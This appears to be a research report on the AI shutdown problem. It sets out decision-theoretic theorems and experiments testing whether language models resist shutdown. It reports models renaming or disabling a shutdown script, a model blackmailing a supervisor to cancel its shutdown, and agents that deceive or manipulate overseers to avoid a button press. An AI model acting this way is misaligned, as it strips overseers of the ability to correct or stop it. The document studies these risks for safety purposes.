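- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
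- It preserves their ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds new systems.

An agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist correction, because it will usually achieve more if it keeps running and keeps its goal. Soares and colleagues study this in a small model where an agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The difficulty is in combining the programmers' utility function for normal work, which may contain mistakes, with another that rewards shutting down after a press.

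Suppose normal work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that the programmers press the button. The agent can deceive them, which lowers the chance to 10%, or provoke them, which raises it to 90%. Either takes effort, which reduces the value of normal work to 9. The table gives the agent's expected utility.

| Value of shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Deceive them | Provoke them |
|---|---|---|---|
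| 4 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 16 | 13.0 | 9.7 | 15.3 |

The agent leaves the programmers alone only if shutting down is worth about as much to it as working. If shutting down is worth much more, an agent that cannot reach its own shutdown button might do deliberate harm to make someone press it.

In *Shutdown seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) nevertheless recommends building AI that wants to shut down. Goldstein argues that such an AI will push its off button if it can reach it, and that if it works out how to escape human control, it will shut down instead of harming people. Goldstein also thinks the risk of manipulation is less serious than it seems.

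### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. A very intelligent AI could still misbehave if it first took control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But an AI that did not care whether the explosives went off would have no reason to do this.

Soares and colleagues examine a version of this idea that adjusts the agent's utility after a press:

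utility after a press = shutdown utility + E[normal utility, if no press] − E[shutdown utility, if press]

Both expected values depend on the agent's first action. The adjustment makes the two cases equally good on average, so the agent will not give up even a little utility to change the chance of a press. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down.

However, the agent has no reason to keep its shutdown behaviour intact. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines obey the shutdown button takes any extra effort, the agent won't do it.

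The agent may even arrange its own shutdown. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Because of the adjustment, it evaluates every action as though the button will stay unpressed. Watching the coin is worth 5. But the agent could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent values this plan at 10 and builds the arm. In more complicated settings, it might take wild gambles and get itself shut down in all but the best outcomes.

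These are faults in one formula, and Soares and colleagues did not prove that every formula must fail. They suspected that no simple combination of the two utility functions would work. They also thought the eventual framework for corrigible reasoning would probably look nothing like theirs.

### Thornley's First Theorem

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley asks for less than full corrigibility. The agent should shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, should not try to cause or prevent the button press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about why this is difficult. They cover more than utility maximisers, because they assume only that the agent acts as if it had beliefs and preferences about trajectories, which are complete sequences of situations and actions. A lottery is a set of possible trajectories with a probability for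 each.

The First Theorem has six premises:

- Option set independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available.
- Backward induction: the agent predicts what it would do at the next step, and uses this to judge its actions now.
- Indifference to attempted button manipulation: if two trajectories differ only in whether the agent tried to interfere with the button, it values them equally.
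- Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries: moving probability between equally good prospects makes no difference to the agent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Better chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y.

The agent can leave the button alone (Leave), make a press less likely (Prevent), or make one more likely (Cause). Suppose the agent discovers facts and expects to find ten if it keeps running and two if someone presses the button.

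| Action | Chance of a press | Expected facts | Expected facts if a press led to ten and no press to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 10% | 9.2 | 2.8 |
| Leave | 50% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cause | 90% | 2.8 | 9.2 |

The proof reaches the same ranking without these expected values:

1. Each action leads to one of two outcomes, a press or no press. The agent doesn't care whether it interfered, so it finds a press equally good after all three actions. The same is true of no press.
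2. By backward induction, it therefore sees the actions as different chances of the same two outcomes.
3. If it prefers no press, the better-chances premise makes it prefer Prevent. If it prefers a press, it prefers Cause.

An agent with any preference about the button therefore interferes with it. The proof also relies on two assumptions outside the list: the agent never chooses an action it likes less than another, and it gives up nothing by interfering with the button.

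### Why useful agents care about the button

The Second Theorem explains why an agent would have such preferences. It keeps option set independence and transitivity and adds completeness. Under these premises, if the agent has no preference between X and Y, then it prefers anything better than X to Y as well. Adding a small bonus to X would therefore make the agent prefer it to Y, which is the test that distinguishes a tie from an unranked pair.

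Thornley applies this to an agent that finds between zero and five facts in either a short or a long trajectory. To be useful, the agent should prefer more facts to fewer when the length is the same. If it is indifferent between a short trajectory with three facts and a long one with five, it must prefer a short one with four facts to that long one. Each short trajectory can tie with at most one long trajectory, so the agent has a preference, and is not neutral about shutdown, in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs.

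The Third Theorem deals with the objection that interfering with the button takes time and energy. It assumes that the agent is patient, meaning that it will sometimes accept less now for more later. Suppose the agent would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and is indifferent to an extra step in which it finds nothing. Then it would rather find nothing at the first step, stay on, and find 101 facts at the second than find 50 facts and shut down. It would give up 50 facts to avoid shutdown, and a more patient agent would give up more.

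The theorem allows for patient agents that don't resist shutdown. An agent may prefer the shorter trajectory and make sacrifices to get the shutdown button pressed, or preventing the press may require a greater sacrifice than it will accept. But developers want patient agents because long projects require patience, so Thornley sees a conflict between being useful and being easy to shut down.

### Which premise could fail?

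Thornley wants researchers to ask, for each premise, whether they could train a useful agent to violate it and whether violating it would keep the agent from interfering with the shutdown button. A quick review found no premise for which both answers were clearly yes. Thorstad mentions philosophers and economists who reject some of the premises as general principles of choice, but does not rely on their objections.

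| Premise | Who rejects it or considers dropping it | What follows for shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Option set independence | Amartya Sen rejects it in general. Thornley thinks utility indifference breaks it. | The agent may stop resisting, but utility indifference has the faults described above. |
| Backward induction | Ken Binmore | Thornley doubts that an agent unable to think one step ahead could be useful. |
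| Indifference to attempted manipulation | Thorstad, for agents that care about people's wishes | The agent may obey requests, if its concern is strong and general enough. |
| Indifference between shifted lotteries | Lara Buchak, who challenges a stronger principle | Thornley cannot see how breaking it would help. |
| Transitivity | Larry Temkin | Thornley cannot see how breaking it would help. |
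| Better chances | Neither Thornley nor Thorstad names a critic | Thornley thinks an agent needs it to act sensibly under uncertainty. |
| Completeness | Thornley | The agent can have no preference about when it shuts down. |
| Patience | Thornley considers dropping it | The agent pays less to interfere, but is also less useful. |

The theorems clearly do not apply to some real systems. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, does not represent the possibility of being switched off and has no way to prevent it. Language models that run code and read email are closer to the agent Thornley describes. If a model's choices change with the wording of a prompt, its preferences may not be stable enough to satisfy the premises. But this would not make it safe, since an inconsistent agent can still sometimes interfere with its off switch.

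### Requests that carry information

Thorstad's main objection to Thornley's theorem is that it leaves out the instruction to stop, which people usually give an agent. Thorstad's dog likes to pick things up on walks and would rather eat them, but once told to drop something, he prefers to drop it and does. The theorem describes an agent's preferences before anyone has asked it to shut down, and Thorstad thinks its preferences afterwards are the ones that matter.

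A shutdown request can change this preference by giving the agent information. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1% chance that its work will end in disaster. It values disaster at −100, success at 10 and shutting down at 0. Continuing has an expected value of 8.9, so it continues. Suppose also that people request a shutdown in 95% of the cases that are heading for disaster and in 5% of the others. After a request, the chance of disaster rises to about 16%, and the expected value of continuing falls to −7.7. The First Theorem then implies that the agent should try to cause its own shutdown.

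An agent may also care whether it has been asked to stop. It might not mind touching the button when nobody has asked, but object to touching it against an order. Such an agent violates the premise of indifference to attempted manipulation.

Thornley doubts that developers could rely on training an agent to dislike interfering with the button. An agent could interfere in too many ways, such as making threats, giving misleading arguments, building a decoy button or creating copies of itself that ignore the real button, and it might learn to avoid only the methods that came up in training. Its dislike might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity.

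Thorstad replies that this specific training is necessary only if the agent is otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe after people have told it to stop. Thorstad's example is a dog that does not always obey, "but he will not eat me". Making an agent that always does what people want is hard, but making one that cares enough to avoid the worst outcomes may be much easier.

This is a good objection to using the theorem as proof that catastrophe is likely. It is less reassuring about the off switch as a safeguard, because people most need the switch when an agent has not learned to care about their wishes. Such an agent will not come to see an outcome as a disaster just because people do.

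### The off-switch game

The off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives a more hopeful result. In the game, a person and an AI assistant have the same goal, but only the person knows what it is. The assistant can take an action, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide.

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. If the assistant waits, the person will allow the action only if it is good, so waiting is worth 6 on average. The assistant leaves the off switch alone because the person's decision is useful information.

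This depends on the person deciding well. If the person decides wrongly in a fraction e of cases, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, and the assistant should wait only if e is below 40%. If the assistant is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so it will act alone even if the person is wrong only 6% of the time. The more the assistant learns about what people want, the less reason it has to defer to people who make mistakes.

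Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that if people are only partly rational, an AI system must explicitly represent its uncertainty about their preferences to remain under their supervision. They add that people who are made to choose between options they cannot rank may choose differently the next time, and that alone can make them look irrational.

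Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that an assistant may bypass even a perfectly rational person if each knows something the other doesn't. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and the assistant knows whether its code is for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

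| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person does best by allowing the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. But if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, which is higher than for any other pair of policies.

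Bypassing the person is in the person's own interest here. The assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, but a person is unlikely to know everything a very capable system does. Garber and colleagues also find that simple remedies, such as telling the person more, telling the assistant less, or letting the two exchange a few messages, can make the assistant defer less often.

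Garber and colleagues still assume that the assistant and the person have the same goal and that the assistant loses nothing by asking. Thorstad, whose argument about requests uses the original game, notes that Sven Neth has challenged the game's result. Soares and colleagues had already raised a more basic worry. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and leave it to learn what satisfies them. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would also resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it is uncertain only about what satisfies them and has no doubt that satisfaction is the right goal.

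### Preferences between trajectories of the same length

Thornley proposes giving up completeness. The agent would have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST), meaning trajectories in which the button is pressed at the same time. It would prefer five facts to four in a short trajectory, and likewise in a long one, but would have no preference between any short trajectory and any long one. It could therefore care about facts without caring when it shuts down, which the Second Theorem rules out for agents with complete preferences.

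Actions usually change the probabilities of several lengths at once, so Thornley adds a second principle, timestep dominance. It tells the agent to compare two actions separately for each time at which shutdown might come. If one action is at least as good for every shutdown time and better for some, the agent prefers it. Suppose blocking the button costs the agent one unit of utility but makes an early shutdown much less likely:

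| | Chance of early shutdown | Utility if shutdown is early | Utility if shutdown is late | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Block the button | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises average utility blocks the shutdown button, but Thornley's agent doesn't, because it does better by not resisting, whether shutdown comes early or late. The argument works only if resisting always has some downside for the agent, and Thornley thinks it does because resisting uses up time, energy or computing power.

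Such an agent would also be reckless. Suppose it can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and people will probably shut it down if it steals. It steals, because $2 is better than $1 no matter when shutdown happens. Thornley accepts this recklessness because an agent that avoided theft only to stay switched on would have the same reason to disable its shutdown button. If the agent did steal, people could shut it down and train it to dislike stealing.

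Thorstad thinks the drawbacks are too great. An agent that satisfies POST treats the length of its life as something it cannot affect. Thorstad compares it to someone who reasons that they will either go to jail or not, and would be richer in both cases if they had not paid their taxes, so they should not pay. In one of Thorstad's examples, an agent collecting coins on a grid can press a button to gain three extra steps. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins. An agent that is neutral about length does so only some of the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. Whether this is worth accepting depends on how likely ordinary agents are to resist shutdown, which is what Thorstad and Thornley disagree about.

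### Do incomplete preferences last?

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent with incomplete preferences would be under pressure to complete them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody presses the shutdown button. The agent earns $1 if nobody presses it, and would earn $2 if somebody tried to and the agent stayed on anyway. The agent could plan to press the button itself when nobody else does, and to block it when somebody tries. The overall chance of a press is still 50%, but the agent now earns $2 instead of $1 when it stays on. It does better without preferring to stay on for one length of time over another, but only by interfering with the button. The plan resembles the mechanical arm that pressed the button after tails.

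Sami Petersen replied in 2023 with theorems about a decision rule. An agent that prefers A+ to A, but cannot rank either against B, might swap A+ for B and then B for A, and end up worse off. Under Petersen's rule, the agent will not accept A once it has passed up A+, but it may still end up with A+ or B. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never knowingly makes itself worse off. The agent also never has to complete its preferences if no unexpected options appear, and if some do, there is a limit to how complete its preferences can become.

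Wentworth objected that whether an agent can be shut down depends on what it does, not on which other plans it could have chosen. An agent might pick a plan at the start that includes interfering with the button, and then follow it. Petersen agreed that the rule alone does not make an agent safe to shut down, and relied on Thornley's other principles for that. Thornley replied that filling in missing preferences would not reverse existing ones, and that an agent following timestep dominance already prefers not to resist. Wentworth became reasonably optimistic but did not consider the matter settled.

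Petersen's theorems counter the claim that incomplete preferences must lead an agent to harm itself. They do not prove that an agent following all of Thornley's principles would leave the shutdown button alone, because Petersen had not yet analysed an agent that combined them. They also cannot show that training would produce an agent that follows the rule.

### Putting shutdown first

Benavoli and colleagues instead give up the Archimedean property of ordinary utilities, which is that no value is infinitely larger than another, so enough of a small good can always outweigh a large one. They propose lexicographic utilities, under which the agent first compares its options by whether they obey a shutdown instruction and considers its task only to break ties. Evading shutdown and discovering a million facts is then worse than obeying and discovering none.

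Thornley's theorems do not assume the Archimedean property, so dropping it is not enough to escape them. The proposal also makes the agent prefer whichever the person instructs, shutting down or staying on. Evading shutdown is then bad in itself, so the agent is no longer indifferent to manipulation. This is close to Thorstad's point about the dog, but with no limit on how much obedience can outweigh. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that such preferences are hard to learn from data.

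An agent that gives obedience absolute priority can still have a reason to influence its instructions. If obeying "stay on" and obeying "shut down" count as equally obedient, the task breaks the tie, and the agent will usually get more done if it persuades people not to shut it down. Soares and colleagues also warned that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might use valuable resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down.

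## How trained systems respond to shutdown

The shutdown theorems describe an agent that interferes with its off switch because it prefers what happens when nobody presses the switch. Language models have interfered with shutdown in several experiments, but they may have done so for other reasons. A model might prefer to stay on regardless of what people want, it might be trying to finish a task somebody gave it, or it might be trying to do what people want but have misread its instructions.

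Resistance to shutdown matches the theorems only if it comes from a preference for staying on. That preference can serve another goal, as with Thornley's fact-finding agent, which wants to keep running only because it will find more facts. An unfinished task can therefore create the preference, but only if the model would still put finishing first after understanding that people want it to stop. Experimenters can test for this by making the instructions clearer or letting the model finish its task before shutdown.

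### The maths task

In Thorstad's view, the most comprehensive test of shutdown resistance is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), they gave thirteen leading models maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would start a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

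Thorstad does not find this surprising, because the models had a task to complete and no instruction to allow the shutdown. When Schlatter and colleagues added an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told that shutdown came first even if it interrupted the task. The figure fell to 2% when the instruction put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

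One instruction was enough to make GPT-5 and o3 allow shutdown, so before that they were probably just continuing the task. Grok 4 often continued even after an instruction that most people would find clear, which looks more like a preference for finishing over stopping. But if that preference were firm, Grok 4's behavior would not depend so much on how the instruction was worded.

Thorstad adds that this was one study of one harmless task, and that one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the remaining problem. He concludes that the results provide little evidence about whether a model would resist shutdown when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe.

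### Clearer instructions

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda ran a similar test on the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to collect maths problems with a command and submit all its answers at the end. The warning came with the third problem, so obeying it meant never submitting anything. Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran each version of the test 1,000 times:

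| What Gemini was told | Share of runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions, and it should keep running the command | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

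A run counted as compliant only if the model's next action was to run the command. The 93% failure rate in the first row therefore includes runs in which the model only tried to save its work or submit early. Some failures in the second row were more serious, such as renaming the shutdown script or removing permission to run it.

The fourth row is evidence against a survival drive, because the threat of replacement made no difference. In the last row, the model did not resist once it had nothing left to do. But this doesn't show whether resistance comes from an unfinished task or a misread instruction, because finishing the task also removes the conflict between the instructions.

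Gemini's written reasoning suggests that misreading was common. The model raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in a third of the failures in the first version and 89% in the second. Sometimes it did nothing because it thought that was how to accept a shutdown, so the third version included an instruction to keep running the command.

The clearest instructions also worked on o3 and its smaller relative o4-mini, neither of which tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. Google DeepMind found that Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well, even in the same test environment. The 100% compliance rate therefore depended on the particular wording, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda do not claim that this wording would work everywhere.

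The researchers concluded that the model resisted shutdown because its instructions were ambiguous, and that this points to a risk of accidents more than to a model with its own agenda. A reader objected that the model had still worked out that shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, and had acted on this reasoning until a stronger instruction outweighed it. The reader expected such reasoning to become more powerful as developers train models on longer tasks. A defender of the study replied that reasoning about a single task differs from a general tendency to stay on, and is enough to explain the results.

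The reader seems to be right that the theorems need only narrow reasoning, because they don't depend on why an agent prefers to keep running. But the preference must also persist after a clear request to stop, and in this test it didn't.

### Requests in the middle of other work

Maths problems with a built-in shutdown script are unusual, so a model may recognise them as a test. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) describe a way to turn any record of an AI agent's work into a shutdown test. They cut the record off at some point, insert a request to stop, and see what a model does next. The model can stop, postpone stopping, refuse, or check a digital signature that shows whether the request really comes from its operator. Carrying on with the work also counts as not complying.

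The tests covered 50 tasks from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software), Terminal-Bench 2 (working at a computer's command line) and SWE-chat (recorded conversations with real developers). Seven models each received six kinds of request at ten points in every task, for a total of 63,000 tests. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

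The signature check matters because outsiders can hide instructions in files or web pages to hijack an agent. A model that obeys every message telling it to stop is easy to sabotage. Biyani and colleagues therefore also ran the tests without a signature check, and planted fake requests in data that the models read during their work. These are the results for Terminal-Bench:

| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without it | Stopped by a planted request |
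|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored 23% of the shutdown requests it could not check, nearly all the fake ones, and none of those whose signatures it verified as genuine. Doubt about who sent the requests explains this pattern much better than a preference for staying on. Without the signature check, an experimenter would have seen only the 23% figure and could easily have mistaken the model's caution for resistance to shutdown.

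Doubt about whether the request is genuine doesn't explain every failure. On SWE-chat, 61% of failures came after the model had checked the signature and confirmed the request. These cases are the study's best evidence of models putting an unfinished task first, though they make up less than 1% of the SWE-chat tests. In one SWE-bench case, Kimi confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was real but postponed it because it had not yet submitted its finished repair.

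A second language model sorted the failures by the reason given. On SWE-chat, the model put the task first in 26% of failures, called the request suspicious in 21% and said the work was nearly done in 8%. In another 18%, it agreed to stop but chose "postpone", apparently because it misunderstood the options. Some models also misread the request. When a message said that the agent had used 95% of its budget and must stop immediately, Kimi wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. The stated reason may not be the real one, and about half of the failures on SWE-bench came with no stated reason.

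The timing of the shutdown request gives some independent evidence. DeepSeek's failure rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% when the request came near the start of a task to 6.1% when it came near the end, as one would expect from a model inclined to finish its task. Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench instead fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mainly because it called fewer of the later requests suspicious.

The models may have behaved well because they recognised a test. Two other language models rated how likely each record was to come from an evaluation. The SWE-chat tests averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 for records of real use, while the tests built from the other two collections scored about 0.95 and 0.98. The low failure rate on SWE-chat is therefore harder to attribute to the models recognising a test. That rate may not hold for newer models, and Anthropic has already released later versions of Fable.

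### Acting before anyone asks

These tests measure what a model does after a shutdown request arrives, while Thornley's theorem is mainly about what happens earlier, when an agent can change the chance that anyone will press the button. Biyani and colleagues point out that a model that manipulated its operator into never asking it to shut down would get a perfect score on their test. They also gave the models only ordinary goals, such as fixing a program, so the results don't cover a model that has acquired a harmful goal in training.

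Thorstad describes an experiment, reported by Anthropic in 2025, in which researchers gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails. From these, the model could work out that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Blackmail is hard to explain as a misunderstanding about which instruction took priority. But the result doesn't show whether the model was protecting a task or itself, or how it would have responded to a clear request to accept the shutdown.

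The theorems' mechanism is easiest to see in much simpler systems. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) mentions a 2017 experiment in which Jan Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent to move around a small grid where an interruption could stop them. One kind, trained with a method called A2C, learned to resist the interruption, while the other, called Rainbow, allowed it. Neither agent used language, so neither could misread an instruction. The A2C agent resisted because resistance earned more reward, but the difference between the agents shows that the training method matters as well as the goal.

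### Training an agent to be neutral

Thornley and colleagues have tried to train agents to have the incomplete preferences that Thornley proposes, which would make the agents neutral about when they shut down. They count an agent as preferring one option if it always chooses it, and as lacking a preference if it chooses at random.

In one experiment, agents are trained on grids containing coins of different values and a button that delays shutdown. In one grid, the agent has four steps, or eight if it presses the button. The best coin it can reach is worth 2 in the shorter time and 3 in the longer. An agent trained in the usual way, with a reward equal to the value of the coins it collects, learns to press the button almost every time.

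To prevent this, Thornley and colleagues use a reward they call DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent plays the same grid many times in a row. On the i-th run, collecting a coin of value c earns

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen its current length in this series, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most it could collect in a run of that length. Dividing by m makes the best short run worth as much as the best long one. The first factor gives less reward for a length that the agent has chosen often.

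Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent always collects the best coin. The first run earns 1. On the second run, repeating that length earns 0.95, and switching to the other earns 1.05. Over 32 runs, an agent that always chooses the same length gets about 16 in total, while one that chooses between the two with equal probability each time gets about 33 on average. The agent can't alternate because it doesn't remember its earlier runs, so its best strategy is to choose a length at random and then do as well as possible within it.

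Two measures record how closely an agent matches this ideal. Neutrality measures how random its choice of length is:

Neutrality = − sum over lengths l of P(l) × log₂ P(l)

P(l) is the probability that the agent chooses length l. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores 0.47, and always choosing the same length scores 0. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen:

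Usefulness = sum over lengths l of P(l) × (expected coins in a run of length l) / (most possible in a run of length l)

Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximizes expected DReST reward also maximizes the score on both measures. Their trained agents came close to the maximum scores. They pressed the button about half the time, then collected the coin worth 3 if they had pressed it and the coin worth 2 if they hadn't. They needed about as much training as ordinary agents to become useful.

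In practice, developers may not know m, the most that an agent could achieve in a given time. Thornley and colleagues therefore left m out in another experiment, so that one length could offer much more reward than the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one coin was worth ten times the other, so a rough estimate of m may be enough.

### From grids to language models

The first agents learned a separate table of choices for a single grid, so they could not show whether neutrality carries over to new situations. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others, using A2C and another standard method, PPO. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on multiple-choice questions about coins and a delay button. These are the scores on grids and questions that did not appear in training:

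| System | Usefulness, usual reward | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, usual reward | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained with PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Network trained with A2C | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

In 1,000 test questions, the language model trained with the usual reward delayed shutdown and took the larger coin every time, which is the preference the theorems describe. The DReST model did so 436 times, and took the smaller coin without delaying shutdown the other 564 times. It kept choosing both lengths even though the values of the coins varied from question to question. This is what we would expect if the model did not rank one length against the other, because if it had valued them equally, a small bonus for one would have settled the choice.

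A model that chooses coins at random may still interfere with its off switch. In a further test, Cullen and colleagues gave the language model a way to influence a human overseer, which would raise its expected reward but reduce oversight. The ordinary model influenced the overseer in 91% of cases and the DReST model in 47%. This is an improvement, but a model that had only learned to pick at random between two options would also do so about half the time.

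A later version of the study, *Towards shutdownable agents* (2026), deals with this problem by using two larger models and questions in which delaying shutdown raises the expected score but lowers the score for every possible shutdown time. A neutral agent should never choose the delay in these questions.

| | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
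| Average probability of delaying shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Questions where delaying was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The training questions involved no chances of this kind, so the models applied what they had learned to a new type of choice. Random choice would have given 50%, and both models ended well below that. Llama had started below 50% and fell further. But the models' probabilities of delaying shutdown, 23% and 30%, were still far above zero.

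On control questions, Qwen still delayed shutdown when doing so improved its score for every shutdown time, as it should under the theory. Llama became reluctant to delay shutdown even then, so it seems to have partly learned a different rule, which is to avoid options that delay shutdown.

In discussing the results, one of the researchers accepted that a neutral agent could still build other agents to help with its work, and that these could resist shutdown. However, exact copies would also be neutral, and a neutral agent would not make any effort to hide what it was building.

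### What neutrality costs

Thorstad's objection that neutral agents give up too much also applies to Usefulness, which Cullen and colleagues use to measure success. In his coin example, pressing the button for extra steps lets the agent collect two coins instead of one, but Usefulness does not reflect the difference because it compares each run only with other runs of the same length. An agent that always presses the button and one that presses it half the time can both score 1, but the first collects an average of 2 coins and the second 1.5. If the extra steps gave access to 100 coins, the averages would be 100 and 50.5.

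As Thorstad says, the number of coins lost has no upper limit. In this example, the neutral agent loses less than half of what an ordinary agent collects, because it still takes the longer run half the time. The share lost could be greater if the agent had more run lengths to choose from.

Cullen and colleagues accept that the expected number of coins would be closer to what people normally mean by usefulness. They don't use it because an agent could get the top score only by always choosing the longer run, and an agent with that preference might resist shutdown. Their networks' higher Usefulness on new grids therefore doesn't answer Thorstad. They suspect the higher score comes from the randomness, which may have kept the networks from overfitting to the training grids.

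The stronger reply is that agents outside a grid rarely choose exactly when they will be shut down, and their actions only change the probabilities. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that under some further conditions, a neutral agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each shutdown time is. It adds up an option's utility for each possible shutdown time, giving them all equal weight. In the earlier example of an agent that could block its shutdown button, leaving the button alone scores 1 + 3 = 4 and blocking it scores 0 + 2 = 2. Such an agent does not need to make choices about its work at random. It behaves like a person who is certain they cannot affect when they die, and who can still be good at their job.

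This reply makes the drawback smaller but does not remove it. If a flat battery counts as shutdown, a neutral robot would not take a minute to plug itself in so that it could work all day, because the minute is wasted however long the robot runs. Developers would have to handle such cases separately. Cullen and colleagues plan to measure how well neutral agents perform by the ordinary standard.

They also acknowledge that training an agent to be reliably neutral may be as hard as giving it the right goals, in which case neutrality would be a poor safeguard against wrong goals. Thornley expects it to be easier, because the rule is simple and developers can easily see how long an agent ran. The experiments so far have not compared the difficulty of the two.

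## Goodhart's law as classification, theorem and measurement

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people start optimising it. The economist Charles Goodhart stated a version in 1975. The law matters for AI because developers usually train systems on a proxy for what they want, such as a learned reward model or a set of software tests. If the two differ, training can produce bad behaviour or the kind of wrong goal that an off switch is meant to guard against.

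Researchers have classified the forms of Goodhart's law, proved theorems about it and measured its effects in trained models. The classification contains no proofs, so it may not be lasting knowledge in the way a theorem is. Many of the theorems describe unlimited optimisation, so they may not matter at the levels of optimisation developers use.

### Four kinds of failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its connection to the goal:

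- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so picking the highest scores also picks lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone.
- Extremal: optimisation leads to extreme cases where the usual relationship no longer holds. Wind gauges may read too low in winds beyond their design limits, so their readings stop tracking the damage.
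- Causal: someone changes the proxy without affecting the goal. A teacher who raises a pupil's recorded grade does not teach the pupil anything.
- Adversarial: another agent exploits the proxy for its own ends. In a story about colonial India, the British authorities paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

Manheim and Garrabrant give a simple model of each kind but don't prove that any goal can't be achieved, so their classification is not an impossibility theorem. They write of "at least" four mechanisms, so the list may be incomplete.

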